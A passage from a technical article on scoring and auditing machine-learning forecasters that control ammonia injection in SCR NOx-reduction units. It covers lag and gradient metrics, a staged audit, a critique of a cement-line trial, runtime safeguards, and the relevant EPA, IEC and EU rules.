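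Engineers can also examine the power spectrum of the forecast errors. In Wu's tobacco dryer, the physical model's errors had a sharp peak at low frequencies, which showed that the model was missing slow drifts. The hybrid model's error spectrum was much flatter, and its average one-step-ahead error in outlet moisture was 0.016 percentage points, compared with 0.250 for the physical model. A flat spectrum means that little predictable pattern remains in the errors, but they can still be large.

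The gradient error, which compares the slopes of the forecast and outcome at each moment, can favour smooth forecasts. Rubini, Khodakarami and colleagues (2025), in *Process-Informed Forecasting of Complex Thermal Dynamics in Pharmaceutical Manufacturing*, used it to score forecasts of temperatures in freeze-drying. They blended the forecasts of ARIMA, a standard statistical model, with the temperature curve in the manufacturing recipe, giving the curve 30 per cent of the weight. This raised the root-mean-square error by 55 per cent but lowered the gradient error by 10 per cent.

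Rubini and colleagues interpret this as better agreement with the process. It may instead reflect smoothing, because the recipe's curve consists of straight lines and blending it in reduces any false wiggles in the forecast. In the eight-minute example, the flat forecast scores best even though it has no step, with an average gradient error of 5.7 mg/m³ per minute, compared with 8.6 for the slope and 11.4 for the step that is one minute late.

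### Separating errors by regime and transition

The simplest addition to an ordinary benchmark is to report errors separately for each operating regime and for the minutes around each transition. The regimes should be defined by something the plant sets or measures directly, such as load or gas flow, rather than by the variability of the target. Signed errors are also worth reporting, because a forecast that is too low for three minutes after every load increase affects the ammonia dose differently from one that is too high as often as too low.

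Besides the excess error described earlier, Zhang, Chen and Wang report the total error around each large change, without subtracting the model's usual error. On solar power, the two measures rank the models differently. iTransformer had a higher total error than TimeBridge (29.0 compared with 23.3) but a slightly lower excess error (15.7 compared with 16.0). Subtracting the usual error makes a forecaster look better if it is also inaccurate the rest of the time. A controller is affected by the total error, while the excess is more useful for diagnosing what happens at a change.

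Neither figure isolates lag, so an engineer needs the lag measurement as well. Having too few transitions is often a bigger limitation. If the standard deviation of the error across transitions is about equal to its mean, 25 transitions give a standard error of 20 per cent of the mean. That is too imprecise to confirm an improvement of 16 per cent, unless the engineer compares both forecasters on the same transitions and their errors rise and fall together.

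## Auditing a forecaster before and after it is given control

Engineers can calculate all of these scores from past records, but those records can't fully show how the plant will respond once the forecaster influences the ammonia valve. An audit therefore also needs tests that increase the forecaster's influence in stages.

### Eight steps for an SCR unit

Suppose an SCR unit normally receives 185 mg/m³ of NOx and has an outlet setpoint of 35 mg/m³, so it removes 150 mg/m³. Its permit limits hourly averages to 50 mg/m³ of NOx and 3 ppm of ammonia slip. Slip is normally 1 ppm. Load changes can make inlet NOx jump by 200 mg/m³ and later drop back. The table gives an order for the audit, with example criteria for this unit.

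| Step | Faults it can find | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State the use and the hazard | Tests that don't match the use | A written statement of what the forecast controls, what harm an error could do and the longest tolerable lag (here 30 seconds) |
| 2. List the balances, delays and regimes | Faulty meters, missing inputs, too short a history window | The plant's own ammonia balance closes within meter uncertainty at low, medium and high load, and the window exceeds the longest delay |
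| 3. Replay past transitions | Lag, over-smoothing, broken balances | In 59 transitions, no lag over 30 seconds and no forecast with less than 80 per cent of the real rise; no average imbalance beyond that in the plant's readings |
| 4. Vary the ammonia dose | A response of the wrong sign or size | The predicted change in outlet NOx has the right sign and is within 25 per cent of the measured change |
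| 5. Run the forecaster and controller on a simulated plant | Oscillation, exploitation of model errors | A phase margin of at least 30 degrees at the longest lag found in the replay, and no simulated hour over a limit |
| 6. Run it beside the plant without authority | Faults in the live data | A month of live results that meet the replay criteria |
| 7. Grant limited authority with a fallback | Faults that arise from the forecaster's own actions | Outlet NOx no more variable and ammonia per kilogram of NOx removed no higher than with the old controller; every test of the fallback stays within limits |
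| 8. Monitor for drift | Gradual or sudden loss of accuracy | The replay criteria still hold after each load change, and the weekly balance still closes |

The 30-second limit is based on the hazard of a late dose. In the earlier example, a one-minute lag after a 200 mg/m³ drop left a surplus of about 97 ppm, which is 1.6 ppm averaged over an hour. The unit's margin is only 2 ppm, so if two such drops can happen in one hour, the lag has to stay below about 37 seconds. NOx is less restrictive because two rises with a one-minute lag add 6.7 mg/m³ to the hourly average, and the margin is 15 mg/m³.

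The catalyst can store ammonia, which gives some extra margin that this calculation ignores. Without that storage, there would be almost no room for lag if the regulator judged one-minute values instead of hourly averages.

### Tests on plant records

Engineers should check the meters before they check the forecaster. An independent analyser, brought in for a few days, can reveal a constant error that is not visible in the plant's own readings. Engineers should also measure each delay separately at low, medium and high load. A four-minute history window, for example, would be too short for Yan and colleagues' unit.

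The list of regimes should include the range of every input in the training data. EPA's *Performance Specification 16* (2017), a US rule for models that estimate emissions in place of an analyser, calls this range the operating envelope. A plant can't use an estimate to show compliance if any input was outside this envelope. The same restriction suits a controller, which can ignore the forecast whenever an input is outside the envelope.

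The replay should use whole transitions that were not used in training. At each moment, the forecaster should receive only the data it would have had then, including the late analyser readings and the values frozen during sample-line cleaning. If 59 transitions pass without a failure, engineers can be 95 per cent confident that at least 95 per cent of similar transitions would pass, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. If one fails, they need 93 transitions in total, with no further failures, to reach the same confidence. At two large load changes a day, collecting 59 transitions takes about a month.

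The amplitude criterion allows some smoothing. A forecast that predicts only 160 mg/m³ of a 200 mg/m³ rise leaves 40 mg/m³ untreated until feedback control corrects for it. If that takes ten minutes, the hourly average rises by 6.7 mg/m³, which is within the margin.

Engineers should also replay the same transitions with two simpler methods, one that repeats the last reading and one that doses from the delayed inlet analyser. A learned forecaster that can't beat both isn't worth the extra risk.

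### Testing the response to ammonia

Because plant records can make ammonia appear to raise NOx, the audit has to test the forecaster's response to ammonia directly. In the first test, which needs only a computer, the engineer raises the ammonia flow in the model's inputs, holds the other inputs fixed and checks that predicted outlet NOx falls. If the forecaster predicts inlet NOx instead, its output shouldn't change, and the safest design leaves ammonia flow out of its inputs.

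Engineers need an experiment on the plant to check how much outlet NOx responds to the ammonia dose. They can switch the dose at random between 2.5 per cent below and 2.5 per cent above normal. This 5 per cent difference should change outlet NOx by about 7.5 mg/m³. Even if none of the extra ammonia reacted, slip would rise by only 1.8 ppm.

If ten-minute averages of outlet NOx have a standard deviation of 5 mg/m³, measuring the effect to within 25 per cent takes about 57 periods at each dose, or 19 hours in total. This experiment is most important for model predictive control, and it has to cover each regime because a cooler catalyst responds less.

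### From a simulated plant to the real one

The simulated plant has to be independent of the forecaster's model, or the test will miss any errors the two share. It should also reproduce the real plant's difficult behavior, such as changing delays and frozen readings. In the earlier example of a loop with a 50-degree phase margin, a 60-second lag would fail this step, but a 30-second lag would leave 33 degrees and pass.

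CISA recommends testing first on infrastructure built for that purpose, then on more realistic systems, including hardware in the loop, before any test in production. A hardware-in-the-loop test connects the plant's real control equipment to a simulated process. It can reveal communication and computing delays that a software-only simulation leaves out.

In the next step, often called shadow operation, the forecaster receives live data and the new controller records the dose it would have injected, but the old controller still runs the valve. This finds practical faults such as a clock that is off by 30 seconds or an input in different units. It can't show how the plant would respond to the new doses, because nobody injects them.

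When the forecaster first gets control of the valve, engineers can limit it to steady load and small changes in dose, then extend it to load changes. Alternating daily between the forecaster and the old controller makes the comparison fair, because fuel and weather then affect both about equally. Engineers should also switch back to the old controller several times, including during a load change, because a fallback that has worked only at steady load may fail when it is needed.

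CISA warns that problems with AI that directly influences control can escalate before operators notice. The switch back therefore has to work automatically at this stage, without relying on a person watching a screen.

### Drift after installation

A model can become less accurate after passing every test, because fuel, equipment and operating practice change. *From Drift to Adaptation to the failed ML model* (Ashraf, Ansar and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from a 660-megawatt coal plant. Two versions of a neural network, trained on five-day and eight-day batches of January data, predicted the pressure drop of flue gas across the air preheater, which warms incoming air. Both explained about 98 per cent of the variance in their test data but failed between 7 and 10 April.

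The relationships between the variables had changed by then. The data had also changed from ten-minute to eight-minute averages, which Ashraf and colleagues acknowledge may have contributed to the failure. A plant could therefore cause a similar failure by reconfiguring its data system, even if the boiler stayed the same.

The paper's alarm went off when the daily average error exceeded twice the original test error three times in a row. Retraining then brought the error nearly back to its original level, but the best retraining method depended on the amount of data. For five-day batches, the paper favours an ensemble of networks, although its listed errors are lowest when only the last layer is retrained.

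An alarm of this kind works for slow drift but would miss repeated lag. Suppose an inlet NOx forecaster has a normal root-mean-square error of 6.9 mg/m³, and once a day it is a minute late for a 200 mg/m³ rise and the drop that follows. The daily error rises to 10.2 mg/m³, still below the alarm level of 13.8. Three such events every day would be needed to set off the alarm. The SCR unit therefore needs a separate check on lag after every load change.

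A retrained model should go through the replay and the dose test again. Because the new records reflect the forecaster's own dosing, the plant should keep making occasional small random changes in dose.

### The cement-line trial

DSPR, the forecaster with the highest consistency scores in Zhang and Wang's benchmark, has directed ammonia injection on a cement line since October 2025. They report that, over a four-hour window they call representative, the line used 9.4 per cent less ammonia than under PID control, and the standard deviation of outlet NOx was 15 per cent lower. They also report that, for three months, ammonia slip stayed below 3 ppm and no safety interlock tripped.

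The trial shows that a controller using DSPR can run a real line for months, which is more than most published forecasters have done. It doesn't show that better consistency scores caused the improvement. The PID controller reacted to measurements and the new one acted on forecasts, so any reasonable forecaster might have produced a similar gain. Also, the benchmark scores come from recorded data, and Zhang and Wang don't say whether any of it came from this line.

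Four hours is too short to establish a 15 per cent change in standard deviation. If readings ten minutes apart are effectively independent, the window contains 24 independent values, and a standard deviation estimated from them is uncertain by about 14 per cent. The ratio of two such estimates is uncertain by about 20 per cent, even before allowing for differences in fuel and production between the two periods.

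The 9.4 per cent ammonia saving needs to be checked against a mass balance. At the typical SCR dose of 1.05 moles per mole of NOx removed, only 4.8 per cent of the ammonia is excess, so eliminating the excess couldn't account for the saving. The line may have been overdosing heavily under PID, which is more likely if it has no catalyst. Otherwise, either less NOx entered during the trial or the controller removed less of it. On the example SCR unit, letting average outlet NOx rise by 14 mg/m³ would save 9.4 per cent of the ammonia with no improvement in control. The average inlet and outlet NOx for the PID and trial periods would settle the question, but Zhang and Wang don't give them.

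The safety record of no trips in three months is encouraging, but the true trip rate could still be as high as one a month at 95 per cent confidence. The slip figure also depends on the averaging time, because a short burst may not show up in an hourly average.

The published account covers the audit's replay on recorded data and the final stage of closed-loop operation. It doesn't describe a test of the response to ammonia, a simulation with the controller, a period in shadow mode or a fallback. East Hope may have done all of this privately, but readers can't judge the results.

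A better trial would put DSPR and its base model, TimeMixer, into the same controller and alternate them with a well-tuned feedforward loop. If the daily standard deviation of outlet NOx varies by 20 per cent from day to day, the trial would need about 28 days on each option to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 15 per cent difference between any two of them. That is 84 days in total, so the three months of operation were long enough for this test.

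### Protection while the forecaster is running

The simplest protection limits how far the forecast can move the dose from what the existing controller would inject. With a limit of 10 per cent on the example unit, the worst underdose leaves an extra 15 mg/m³ of NOx untreated, which raises the outlet from 35 to exactly 50 mg/m³. The worst overdose adds about 7 ppm of slip, and the hourly average slip would reach its limit after about 16 minutes.

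However, the same limit removes most of the benefit. A 200 mg/m³ jump in inlet NOx requires more than double the normal dose, but a 10 per cent adjustment covers only 15 mg/m³ of the jump. A wider limit would let the forecaster adjust the dose more during load changes, but a bad forecast would then do more damage.

A limit on how fast the ammonia dose can change prevents sudden bursts but can itself cause lag. If the dose can rise by only its normal amount each minute, it takes 80 seconds to catch up with that jump. This leaves as much NOx untreated as a 40-second lag would, which exceeds the audit's limit unless the forecast comes early enough for the dose to start rising before the jump.

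Residual alarms respond to errors that last. In the earlier ammonia balance, noise gave the residual a standard deviation of 3.8 moles per minute, which falls to about 1 mole per minute when averaged over 15 minutes. An alarm set at 4 moles per minute, about 5 per cent of the dose, would go off falsely once or twice a year, or more often if the noise persists from minute to minute. It could detect a drifting meter or a leak, but not a late dose, because the surplus ammonia is measured as slip and the balance still closes.

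A second alarm can compare each forecast with the reading that follows. With a 60-second forecast and a 60-second analyser delay, the comparison comes two minutes after the forecast, by which time a one-minute error has ended. The alarm can therefore stop a run of late forecasts but not the first one. CISA notes that false alarms distract operators and can lead to further mistakes.

When an alarm goes off, an input leaves its envelope or the forecast stops arriving, control should return to PID or to the older feedforward loop. The PID controller has to track the current valve position while on standby, or the valve will jump when control switches over. The setpoint may have to change too. If steadier control has let operators raise it from 35 to 42 mg/m³, the PID controller takes over with only about half its former margin, possibly in the middle of a load change.

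The last layer is the safety instrumented system. It needs its own sensors, logic and shut-off valve, because a fault in shared equipment could disable both control and protection. For example, the safety system might stop the ammonia supply when a detector finds a leak. That protects people, but the unit then releases all of its NOx.

Even together, these protections leave gaps. A forecast that is a minute late can stay within every limit. A model can move the dose the wrong way in small permitted steps until it reaches the dose limit or feedback stops it. An outlet analyser that reads 10 per cent low gives the forecaster, the PID controller and the alarms the same wrong value, and only an independent measurement will reveal the error.

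### The US rule for predictive emission monitoring

A plant must pass the US Environmental Protection Agency's Performance Specification 16 to use a predictive emission monitoring system to show compliance. These systems estimate current emissions from readings such as fuel flow and temperature. A plant does not have to pass the specification to use such a model to control ammonia. The specification took effect on 24 April 2009 (EPA, 2009) and is still listed in the eCFR, the online code of US federal regulations.

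For a model that shows continual compliance, EPA requires at least 27 comparisons with a reference measurement, nine each at low, medium and high load. Each typically lasts at least 21 minutes, and the test uses only its average. The main score is relative accuracy,

$$\text{RA} = \frac{|\bar d| + t\,s_d/\sqrt{n}}{\overline{\text{RM}}}\times 100\%,$$

where $\bar d$ is the average difference between model and reference, $s_d$ is the standard deviation of those differences, $n$ is the number of comparisons, $t$ is a statistical constant (2.306 for nine comparisons) and $\overline{\text{RM}}$ is the average reference value. The limit is 10 per cent above 100 ppm and 20 per cent between 10 and 100 ppm.

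This test would miss a flattened peak. If outlet NOx is 30 ppm for 20 minutes and 80 ppm for one, the average is 32.4 ppm, and a model that predicts a constant 32.4 ppm has no error in the average. The test would also miss most lag, because lag has little effect on a 21-minute average at steady load, and EPA tells testers to consider the system's response time when they match the two records.

The additional statistical tests don't fill the gap. One compares the variance of the model's values with that of the reference. EPA sets a minimum for the reference variance, which makes sense only if the test is meant to catch models that vary too much, so a model with flat output would pass. Another requires a correlation of at least 0.8 across all three loads, which a model can achieve just by tracking the load.

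Suppose the reference averages at the three loads are 20, 30 and 40 ppm, with a standard deviation of 3 ppm at each. A model that outputs only the correct average for each load would have a correlation of about 0.94. If its differences from the reference averaged zero at low load, its relative accuracy there would be about 12 per cent, well below the 20 per cent limit.

The specification doesn't include a mass-balance check either. But its reference measurement is independent of the plant's instruments, so it can reveal a constant error that a model has learned from a faulty NOx analyser.

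After certification, EPA requires a daily check of the input sensors, a yearly test of nine comparisons at normal load, and an audit of three 30-minute comparisons in each of the other quarters. A plant that passes all of these for a year can reduce the audits to one a year. It must repeat the full certification after a failed audit or a change that could significantly affect emissions. The plant has 60 operating days or 180 calendar days to do this, whichever ends first, which is far too long to let an unverified forecaster control ammonia.

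### Functional safety standards

IEC 61511 (2003, second edition 2016) is the international standard for safety instrumented systems in the process industries. It requires plants to identify hazards, decide how much each protective function must reduce the risk, and test those functions throughout their life. It doesn't require them to score forecasts, so complying with it wouldn't reveal a lag, a flattened peak or a broken balance in the forecasts an ordinary controller uses.

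A bad forecaster can still undermine the risk calculation behind a safety system. Suppose a protective function fails once in every 200 times the plant needs it. If control faults push the plant past its trip limit once in ten years, the protection will fail about once in 2,000 years. If a new forecaster causes those faults to happen once a year, the protection will fail about once in 200 years, even though the safety system is unchanged. Engineers should repeat the hazard assessment when they give a forecaster control.

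ISO/IEC's technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (January 2024) covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect AI-controlled equipment, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. An SCR forecaster with a separate safety system belongs to the second category. The report describes risk factors and methods that could prompt an engineer to look for lag, but it doesn't provide a pass-or-fail test for lag.

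A more detailed series, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is in preparation. BSI, the British standards body, describes it as a guide for developing safety-related systems that use AI, with specific material on machine learning. According to the listing for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, the third part, on examples of application, was still a committee draft when comments closed on 11 April 2026.

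### Government guidance and the EU AI Act

The voluntary guidance that CISA and its partners issued on 3 December 2025 advises plants to log the AI's inputs and outputs, identify the states in which it becomes unreliable, and set thresholds for returning to non-AI control. A plant that followed this advice thoroughly would probably find a serious lag during load changes. But the guidance gives no numerical limits and no specific test for lag, peaks or balances, so a plant could also follow it by measuring only average error. According to the guidance, current AI standards are mostly written for office and business computing rather than industrial control.

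The EU AI Act places its strictest general obligations on high-risk systems. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, the law firm McCann FitzGerald's summary of the European Commission's draft guidelines, explains that under the critical infrastructure category, a system is high-risk only if it is intended as a safety component and meets further conditions. That category covers digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but not cement plants.

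*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, has since narrowed the meaning of a safety component. A system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, but not if it is intended only for automation or performance optimisation. Most forecasters for ammonia injection would therefore fall outside the high-risk rules, even at a power station.

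However, a component also counts if its failure endangers health, safety or property. There is a stronger case for including a grid operator's wind forecaster than an ammonia controller, because a missed ramp can contribute to power cuts. The operator could argue that reserves and load shedding exist to contain such errors. It is still unclear how regulators will decide.

The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to National Law Review, it moved the high-risk obligations for critical infrastructure from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The obligations for AI in products under EU safety legislation now start on 2 August 2028. The European Union gave late technical standards as one reason for the delay.

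Even then, the Act's requirements cover accuracy and robustness in general terms. Whether an assessment finds a late forecast, a flattened peak or a broken balance will depend on the standards and on the tests the provider chooses. Systems of a type already on the market before the deadline can also continue without new obligations unless their design changes significantly. The amendment's explanation of this grace period doesn't specify whether retraining a forecaster on new plant data counts as such a change.
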